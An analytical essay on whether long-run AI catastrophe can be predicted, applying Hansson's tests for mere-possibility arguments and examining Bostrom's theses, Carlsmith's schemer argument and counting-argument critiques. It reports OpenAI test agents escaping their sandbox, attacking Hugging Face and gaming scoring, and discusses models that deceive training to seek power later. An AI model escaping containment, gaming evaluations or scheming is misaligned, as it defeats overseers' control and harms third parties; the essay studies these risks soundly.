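# Whether long-run technological catastrophe can be predicted or only shown to be possible

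## What a forecast of catastrophe claims

A forecast of technological catastrophe is a claim that some technology may kill a large part of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People have made such forecasts about nuclear weapons, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and, most prominently in the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI). Older warnings of overpopulation have much the same form. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can know of such a catastrophe in advance or only show that it is possible.

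People who issue these warnings differ in what they claim. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). A year earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had published a book about superhuman AI whose thesis is its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

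If the decade ends without a catastrophe, Coxon's sentence will not be refuted, because many possible things never happen. Hubinger's will also be hard to fault, since he put the chance of survival at nearly nine in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares made a riskier claim, which would be false if someone built such a system by present methods and humanity survived.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and existential catastrophe

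Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody is known to have built one, and the forecasts above concern future systems. The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger himself rates the risk from today's models as low.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. It can arise because developers do not write a system's aims into it. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that training begins with billions of random numbers, the model's weights. After every output, an automated procedure adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the right answer more probable, and it repeats this billions of times. Developers can observe the resulting behaviour, but they understand little of how the weights produce it.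 Misalignment need not be catastrophic. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get around it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

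An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as the death of every living human, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count, and civilization could collapse without extinction. The second half of the definition is broader and covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, includes both halves when it asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. Hubinger's post concerned only the death of all humans.

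### Five strengths of claim

A claim that a technology will end in catastrophe can have any of five strengths, and each needs more support than the one before.

1. *Conceivable.* Someone can describe the event without contradiction. A coherent story is all the evidence this needs, and only a contradiction in the story would refute it.
2. *Consistent with known science.* No established law or observation rules the event out. The support is a check of the story against what physicists, biologists and others have found, and a new finding can overturn it. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed polymer form of water, might replace all the natural water on Earth and destroy life. Soon afterwards scientists showed that polywater does not exist, as the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2005) recounts in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*.
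3. *Plausible enough to investigate.* There is a specific reason to expect the event from this technology, for instance a mechanism with some steps that people have already observed. The claim fails if a step turns out not to work, or if the same reason applies equally to every other technology.
4. *Probable to a stated degree.* The forecaster attaches a number to a defined event and a time span. Support can come from frequencies in comparable cases, from a tested model, or from the forecaster's own record. A single outcome seldom refutes the number, but a long run of outcomes can, and so can the discovery of a mistake in its grounds.
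5. *Known in advance.* The forecaster has a high credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability), and others can check the grounds for it. The claim fails if the event does not come when the forecast requires it, or if the check turns up a premise that is false or that nobody can support.

The word "could" fits the first three strengths equally well, which is why so many people can agree to it. In 2023 AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. International Business Times quotes it in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A signatory might have put the probability at 1% or 60%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went a little further in September 2026, when he said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control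 in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Nobody can score that claim later, because it doesn't include a number.

Evidence of how often something causes harm can justify moving from the claim that it can cause harm to a stronger claim. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, imagines a speaker who tells a friend to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill. The friend replies that eggs, meat and milk can apparently kill too, and that nobody can give up everything. The speaker answers that the dangers of those foods are uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking. This second argument succeeds because it cites a record of deaths, which the first did not.

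An outcome can be "known in advance" without being certain. Doctors know in advance that a patient with symptoms of rabies will almost certainly die, though a few such patients have lived. They are very confident of this, and anyone can look up the cases that support their confidence. So the fact that nobody can be sure of the future is not an objection to a claim of this strength.

A credence can be high or low regardless of how well it is supported. A doctor who gives a smoker a 10% chance of lung cancer, based on case counts among similar smokers, has a low credence with good support. Someone who is 95% sure of an AI catastrophe because the story feels right has a high credence with no support, and it would still have been unsupported if the catastrophe happened. Only a credence that is both high and open to checking counts as knowledge in advance. A well-supported 10% is a weaker claim,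 though it may be reason enough to act.

### How far apart the estimates lie

Public estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI span almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

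AI Impacts, which has the widest sample, put its question to researchers in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 invitations received a reply, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a self-selected audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the discussion began.

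Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, but a good part of it comes from people answering different questions. The table adds estimates from four more sources: *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) for Williams and Irving, Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'* for Soares, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* for its expert panel, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* for experts the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted.

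| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reportedly) | 70% | human extinction | 3 years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Nate Soares | over 50% | human extinction | 10 years | none |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none given | none |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | death of all humans | 10 years | none |
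| AI researchers (median) | 10% | extinction or similar disempowerment | none given | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (median) | 10% | over a tenth of humanity dead within five years | by 2100 | rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| More than 270 experts, MIT | 10% | over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 5 years | no further safeguards |

Four of these rows stand at 10% or just above it, and they are four different claims. A financial loss of $100 billion would satisfy the one in the last row without a single death. (That last figure is also the shakiest: Scribner prints higher ones, from 12.8% to 21.5% depending on the danger, from what appears to be the same group of experts.)

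### Conditional forecasts, and forecasts of when

A conditional forecast concerns what follows if a stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast also takes in the chance that the condition holds. Let C be the catastrophe and B the event that someone builds superintelligence within the period. Then

P(C) = P(B) × P(C | B) + P(not B) × P(C | not B),

where the bar means "given that". Yudkowsky and Soares's title is a claim about P(C | B) alone. Soares's figure in the table is a claim about P(C) for the next ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that the book's thesis amounts to P(C | B) = 0.95, that extinction follows soon after the building, and that without superintelligence there is no risk. To get above 50%, Soares must then put P(B) above roughly 0.53. Another reader might accept the 0.95 in full, expect a treaty to hold P(B) down to 0.05, and arrive at just under 5%. These two would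 appear to disagree tenfold about the danger of AI, when they disagree only about what companies and governments will do. This is also why Soares can consistently hold that catastrophe is not inevitable and call on governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems, as International Business Times reports in *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

A forecast's conditions also affect whether it can be tested. If governments regulate AI next year, the condition for Williams's 70% will not be met, and nobody will learn from events whether the estimate was sound.

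In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. An overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepted both figures, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would arrive at 6%.

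The chance that something happens by a given year can never exceed the chance that it happens at all. AI Impacts reasons in its *FAQ* that a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance for all time. Irving's 50%, which has no time horizon, is therefore compatible with a small figure for the coming decade. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately whether and when a much smaller event would happen, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that it would happen by the end of 2050 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 31% chance by 2035.

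Retellings easily distort a forecast's date. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk restates this as "by 2030", and a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade". Both versions keep his 10% but cut the period by more than half, which makes the claim considerably stronger than his.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists sort choices by how much the chooser knows. Under *risk*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Hansson gives the example of a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, who can calculate the chance of every result. Under *uncertainty*, the chooser knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. An explorer about to enter an unexplored part of the jungle knows it has tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack.

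Under *great uncertainty*, people lack probabilities and may also not know what their options are, what could follow from them, whether to rely on the experts, or how to value the results. Hansson's example is nanotechnology as it stood in 2005. Critics feared that self-replicating machines might one day replace the human race, while enthusiasts expected devices in the bloodstream to clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether engineers could ever build either kind of machine, or what it would look like.

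Estimating the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is more like estimating the risks of nanotechnology in 2005 than calculating the odds at roulette, because no one knows what design such a system would have. Some experts distrust their own figures. Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

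People can state a credence about anything, however uncertain, and many who favour probabilistic reasoning would say they should, but stating a number does not change what they know. Hansson therefore insists on separating probabilities based on observed frequencies from those based on experts' estimates, and every figure in the table is an expert's estimate. Shendruk objects that no data support the 10%, and she is right if data means a record of similar events. But an argument can also support a credence, and whether one does here depends on its premises. For nanotechnology in 2005, Hansson concluded that meaningful probabilities were often unavailable, and that people's reasoning about what "can" happen was what remained to be examined.

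## Arguments from mere possibility

People who have no probabilities to go on often argue directly from what a technology can do to what everyone should do about it. Hansson calls this a *mere possibility argument*. Its negative version runs:

- A can lead to B.
- B should not be realized.
- So A should not be realized.

Someone could argue that nanotechnology could lead to new means of mind control, so nobody should develop it. Someone else could argue that it could lead to something good, such as a device that clears blocked arteries, so people should develop it. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments for its form alone has to accept the other, and so has to conclude that people both should and should not develop nanotechnology.

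### When a bare possibility is enough

Some of these arguments are still good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it may be loaded. The visitor should listen, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded. By contrast, a campaigner might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they may prove toxic after years of use. Stopping that research could mean losing cures that are better than present treatments. The visitor gives up only a moment's amusement, and putting the pistol down won't kill anyone.

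The pistol case has another advantage that Hansson does not mention. Everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, and the only doubt is whether this one is loaded. With an untried technology, how it would cause harm is usually also in doubt, so the pistol example supports warnings about such technologies less than it seems to.

Physicists faced an argument of this kind in 2008, before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, and the physicist Frank Close called the idea ridiculous. *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, replied that Close did not know that destroying the Earth was impossible, and that nobody may gamble with all present and future goodness, however good the odds.

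Anyone can make up as many arguments from mere possibility as they like, because causes branch and interact so unpredictably that almost any action might end in disaster. A new drug might have fatal side effects, terrorists might find a use for any new device, and nearly anything people do or fail to do might start a quarrel that grows into a war. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), borrows a case from King, Whitaker and Jones's *Speculative Ethics* (2011): a chemical made in some laboratory might set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, but it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for that reason. "Unknown unknowns" are even easier to invoke, since nobody has to describe them. Crease, in *Unknown unknowns* (2016), says that people do science a disservice when they cite them as grounds for closing particle colliders.

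A possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to choose between them, and Hansson would leave it out of most decisions. He warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, and against noticing mainly those that suit one's own side. Passionate or wealthy campaigners on one side of a dispute make both mistakes more likely, and the fears they spread can persist after the reasons for them are gone. For example, in July 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. In February 1975 they agreed on safeguards and resumed work. Hansson writes that massive evidence has since shown that they were right, yet some activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with unknown and possibly disastrous effects.

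### Two tests

To sort the relevant possibilities from the rest, Hansson proposes two tests. Each is a search for a rival possibility.

In the *test of alternative effects*, one keeps A fixed and looks for an opposite outcome, B′, that A can also lead to. B′ defeats the original argument if it is no less plausible than B and if bringing it about is at least as urgent as avoiding B. For example, critics of nanotechnology warned of brain implants that control behaviour, but surgeons might use the same kind of implant to restore disabled people's movement and sensation.

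Another of Hansson's cases shows how the test can take several rounds. Engineers may one day build flying robots the size of insects, and armies may attack with them. Armies may also use them to gather intelligence, and if states that know more about each other are less likely to go to war, the robots could help to keep the peace. The critic can reply that terrorists might attack with them too, and the defender can answer that spying robots would leave terrorists fewer places to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open. He values the test because both sides have to state their assumptions, for instance that better weapons make wars more likely or worse.

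The words "no less plausible" cover cases where people cannot tell which outcome is more plausible. If they have evidence that B is likelier, they should use it, and B′ then no longer defeats the argument. Even when B′ does defeat the argument, this proves less than Hansson's scheme suggests. He writes the conclusion as "A should be realized", but concedes in a note that two equally important outcomes only cancel out. That removes a reason for stopping A without showing that A is safe.

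In the *test of alternative causes*, one supposes instead that A does not happen and looks for a way that B, or something just as bad, could still come about. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson points out that such divides already exist in sanitation, food, medicine and computing. Any useful technology can be expected to add another, including whichever ones would get the money if nanotechnology did not. The test also applies to promised benefits. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or anywhere at all. The hope of cheap fresh water was therefore a reason to fund research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular.

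Many objections to new technologies are likely to fail this test, because people raise the same ones against one technology after another. Swierstra and Rip (2007), in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, concluded that the moral debate about nanotechnology followed the same patterns as debates about new technologies in general. They did find some issues specific to nanotechnology, including handing agency over to smart devices.

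Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, considers arguments of this symmetrical kind weak and preliminary, because each side has picked out only some of the possible effects and a fuller analysis will make both arguments obsolete. He suggests treating them as rough aids for building better ones. That seems right, and it means the tests can only remove bad reasons from a debate, not supply the evidence that a good reason needs.

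### Hansson's five steps

In 2011 Hansson made the tests the third step of a longer procedure. It begins with a search for possibilities that support different conclusions, so that nobody has to rely on the ones campaigners supply.

Scientists then examine the possibilities the search has found, and may refute some and make others more specific. They refuted the collider argument because, as Hansson notes, particles from space already strike the planet all the time with energies at least as high as the collider's. They also refuted the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Studies found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. The claim remains possible only in the barest sense, in which skipping ropes may also cause autism and the vaccine may protect against it.

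In the fourth step, people judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Under Hansson's three criteria, a possibility deserves more weight if it is novel, so that past experience is a poor guide; if its effects have no limit in space or time; or if it interferes with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem. Some technologies may meet the last criterion by design. *Living with Uncertainty*, published in the same journal issue as Hansson's article on nanotechnology, foresees engineers who will consider themselves successful when their creations surprise them.

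The fifth step is *hypothetical retrospection*, described in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson 2007). The chooser imagines looking back from one possible future and considers whether the decision was morally acceptable given what was known when it was made. The chooser repeats this for each important future, always judging by present values. Regret alone does not count against a decision. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building where no fire ever breaks out. The owner was still right to install it, because a fire was possible. If a fire does break out instead, the owner may wish he had bought a far more expensive sprinkler system, but he may still have been right not to, because a fire was improbable and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

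In Hansson's notation, f(a, v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements when the chooser looks back from viewpoint v, with 0 for no violation. The chooser should look for an option that scores 0 from every viewpoint and, if there is none, choose the one whose highest score, max f(a, v) over all v, is lowest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installing nothing scores 9 after a fatal fire, sprinklers score 4 if the money is spent and no fire comes, and the alarm never scores above 2. The owner should then choose the alarm. This rule differs from simply avoiding the worst outcome because each score already reflects whatever the owner knew about the probability of a fire.

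People who disagree about a technology will still disagree about the scores, and no step in the procedure determines them. Hansson did not intend the procedure as a mechanical filter. In *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016), he rejects any decision rule that excludes a type of information in advance, and calls for a process that can take in arguments nobody has foreseen.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

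In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) objects instead to how writers use a possibility once it has been granted for the sake of argument. A writer starts with a possible technical development, moves to a consequence that demands attention now, and drops the "if" along the way. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". His clearest example is research on ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. He objects that this soon turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research will succeed is complicit in murder. In the notation used earlier for conditional forecasts, the writer argues for a claim about P(C | B), and readers take it as a claim about P(C).

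Trend lines can also make a mere possibility look like a prediction. Implants let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, a similar rate of progress would bring them to roughly the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that spelling by concentration may not be an early stage of communicating thoughts, in which case there is no trend to extend. He adds that people confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build, which is a much smaller set.

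Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody called for an ethics of life under water. With remote technologies, he thinks, people skip the first stage and devote scarce ethical concern to futures that may never come. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a working group that met near Edinburgh, records that he opened by saying he was not really in favour of studying the ethics of human enhancement at all.

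One of Nordmann's targets was an argument about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this treated two uncertain outcomes as equally probable. That reading is a little harsh, since Bostrom concluded only that the alternative deserved consideration. Human-level AI also now looks like a poor example of an incredible future. By 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, could describe general-purpose models as on a path towards human-like breadth. But human-level AI became more credible because of evidence about actual systems. In 2007, the fact that nobody could rule it out was as weak a reason to take it seriously as Nordmann said.

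### Roache's reply

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued against Nordmann that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientific progress would continue without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thinks a case's importance depends on how much value is at stake, not on whether it is speculative, so an unlikely event can matter more than a likely one if its consequences are bad enough. Her example, in a passage Hansson quotes, is the collider, which had prompted a lawsuit over an extremely slim chance that it would destroy the Earth.

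The example supports Roache's case for studying remote dangers. Physicists could dismiss this one only because some of them had studied it, which a rule against considering remote cases would have prevented. The example does not justify going straight from the possibility to a ban. Roache also leaves Nordmann's complaint about the vanishing "if" mostly unanswered, since a person can study a remote case carefully and still report it as a forecast.

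Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, whom Hansson also quotes, defend speculation more strongly than she does. They would treat most technological possibilities as reasonable until somebody proves otherwise, because people once thought telephones and aeroplanes impossible. But a list of successes is weak evidence of how often people wrongly call a technology impossible, unless someone also counts the inventions that never came. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which looks mainly at computing, makes the more modest claim that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

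Lazar extended the dispute to AI. He rejects the idea that attention to future dangers must come at the expense of present ones, because he thinks whether it does is an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance. But he agrees with the critics that much of the theory of existential risk from AI is deterministic, because its proponents infer the outcome from the technology alone and ignore the society that will use it. He would keep to a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, he wants claims about particular hazards to stay conditional. In his view, whether radically transformative AI falls inside the horizon depends on whether it will resemble today's systems and enter a world like today's. He thinks both are likely enough, but says that reasonable experts disagree.

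### An AI that escapes human control

One such argument is that advanced AI can escape human control, so it should not be built. But an escape might do little harm if developers caught the system early. To outweigh everything else AI might do, the escape must end in existential catastrophe.

A defender of AI will first reply that advanced AI might prevent some other existential catastrophe, for example by finding a vaccine in time to stop an engineered pandemic that would have killed everyone. Preventing that extinction is as urgent as avoiding one caused by AI. If nobody can say which possibility is more plausible, the two cancel out, and the argument against building AI fails as it stands.

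The critic can then apply the test of alternative causes to the vaccine. Biologists might find it with weaker AI systems that can't escape, or with no AI at all. As with cheap desalination, the possible rescue is a reason to do research on vaccines, but it is a reason to build advanced AI only if somebody shows that the vaccine can't be found without it. The rescue also requires that the AI stay under control long enough to help. The defender may answer that nobody knows whether weaker systems would be enough, and the two sides can't settle that without evidence about what such systems can do.

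The defender can also look for other causes of the catastrophe, and whether the critic's argument passes this test depends on whose decision A is. If A is one company's choice, a rival may build the same system and lose control of it just as easily, so the argument gives the company no reason to stop unless its restraint would slow the others down. If A is a choice by everyone together, the argument passes, because no one would build the system if they all decided against it.

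Nuclear war is relevant to the argument only if building AI would make it more or less likely. Otherwise, since it could happen with or without AI, it belongs to the background uncertainty that Hansson sets aside. Under a literal reading of Hansson's scheme, however, the possibility of nuclear war would defeat the argument, because it is a comparable disaster that could happen without AI.

Part of the original argument is also too general. "Its makers may lose control of it" applies to engineered microbes and many other inventions. The worry more specific to AI is that people give a system agency, and it may then act to keep them from stopping it. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) calls a possibility realistic only if it has positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. A lack of contrary evidence is not enough. The worry about AI now has some positive support,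 because the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 are a precedent for the first step towards a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has observed the later steps. If future systems are very unlike present ones, even this precedent is weak evidence about them.

The possibility ranks high on Hansson's criteria of seriousness because it is novel, it is permanent by definition, and it would involve systems as complex as economies and governments. But a catastrophe that only AI could have prevented would be just as permanent, so permanence gives no reason to weigh one possibility more heavily than the other.

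The original argument supports only a narrower claim. If anyone builds AI systems that pursue aims on their own and whose workings their developers cannot check, those systems may escape control, which cannot happen if no one builds them. This claim is plausible enough to investigate, which is the third of the five strengths of claim. It is a reason to study how such systems behave before making them more capable, and to find out how much of the benefit weaker systems could provide. Anyone who concludes that advanced AI should not be built must also show that the catastrophe is more plausible than the rescue.

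## From possible to likely in the case for AI catastrophe

People who argue that an AI catastrophe is likely, not just possible, usually start from two theses in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), one about the goals an intelligent system could have and the other about the means it would use to reach them. Neither thesis is about the systems that companies train, so a forecast also requires a reason to expect that training will produce dangerous goals. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone has such a reason.

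### Bostrom's two theses

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

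Bostrom can accept that there are moral truths, and even that anyone who fully understood them would act on them, and still deny that a superintelligence would have to be kind. A system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding takes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. But it shows only that a superintelligence with a terrible goal could exist, and by the same thesis one with a splendid goal could exist too. Bostrom adds in a note that his claim is about logical possibility, not about how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal.

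The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom suggests survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers all of these. Even a system with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on using resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Bostrom adds that an agent may have little reason to expand if it has no easy way to collect resources or faces rivals as strong as itself.

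Together, the theses imply that a system whose only goal was to calculate pi could have reason to take the resources people live on and to remove anyone who might interfere. Bostrom's article addresses only briefly whether anybody would build such a system, saying that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That made sense for a system whose programmers write its goal down, because pi is much easier to define than welfare. But developers don't write down the goals of present systems, and nobody knows how to train a network to care only about pi either. In his 2014 book, Bostrom said he could see the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, but Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that he never states that argument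 in full.

### The premises and their strength

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has stated the argument more fully, in six premises about what will happen by 2070. Thorstad (2026) sets them out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, and some are much better supported than others.

1. *Possibility.* It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that pursue goals on their own. This is a dated forecast about engineering, and progress since Carlsmith first made it in 2021 has made it more probable.
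2. *Incentives.* People will have strong reasons to build such systems. Companies already spend heavily on trying, so this premise has the best support of the six.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Researchers have seen small systems pick up the wrong goal, which makes the premise plausible enough to investigate. Nobody has measured how much harder it would be.
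4. *Power-seeking.* Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. The main support is instrumental convergence, a claim about tendencies.
5. *Disempowerment.* The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. This is consistent with known science, but nobody has observed anything close to it.
6. *Catastrophe.* The loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. If the loss is permanent, this is true almost by definition, though some philosophers deny that a future without people would have to be a bad one.

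The gap between possible and likely is widest for alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Thorstad argues that defenders of both rely on instrumental convergence, and he thinks they conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The argument needs a still stronger claim, that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

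Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. Similarly, being a billionaire might serve Gallow's ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, use the example of states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor.

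Defenders of the argument sometimes reply that a superintelligence could gain power with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is assuming something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to avoid. He is right about downsides such as human deaths, which only some agents would mind. He is less convincing about time and effort, because a more capable system needs less of both to get a given result, whatever it wants.

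### Counting goals

One way to try to show that catastrophe is likely, and not just possible, is to count outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, in which a person draws from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys and concludes that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Applied to AI, the argument is that if only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, a superintelligence will probably have a goal that is not.

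Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applied this reasoning to schemers, which he defines as models that perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because the goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, and, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

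He put his own probability at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained by roughly the standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. Counting goals literally would have given a figure close to 100%, so he evidently doesn't accept the literal count.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of Carlsmith's argument. A network that overfits has in effect memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones. Vastly more of the possible ways to fit the examples fail on new ones than succeed, so by Carlsmith's reasoning training should nearly always produce overfitting. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that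 answer all 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of those functions get most other sums wrong. But networks trained on this task do learn to answer new problems.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, built such bad networks on purpose. They trained image-sorting networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. Some had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new examples right. So ordinary training avoids many bad solutions that are close to the one it finds.

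The number of bad solutions alone doesn't show how often training will find one, because training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. One could object that overfitting became rare only after engineers learned to prevent it, and that nobody yet has equivalent methods for scheming. That is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't justify inferring likelihood from a count of possible solutions.

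The parody is weaker as a reason to expect good goals. Researchers can detect overfitting by giving a network new problems, but a schemer would do well on those too, at least when it recognized them as a test. We would therefore expect trained networks to do well on such tests whether or not they were scheming. Belrose and Pope offer separate reasons to think schemers unlikely. One is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested. They only outline this argument, and it would need evidence from systems that plan over long periods.

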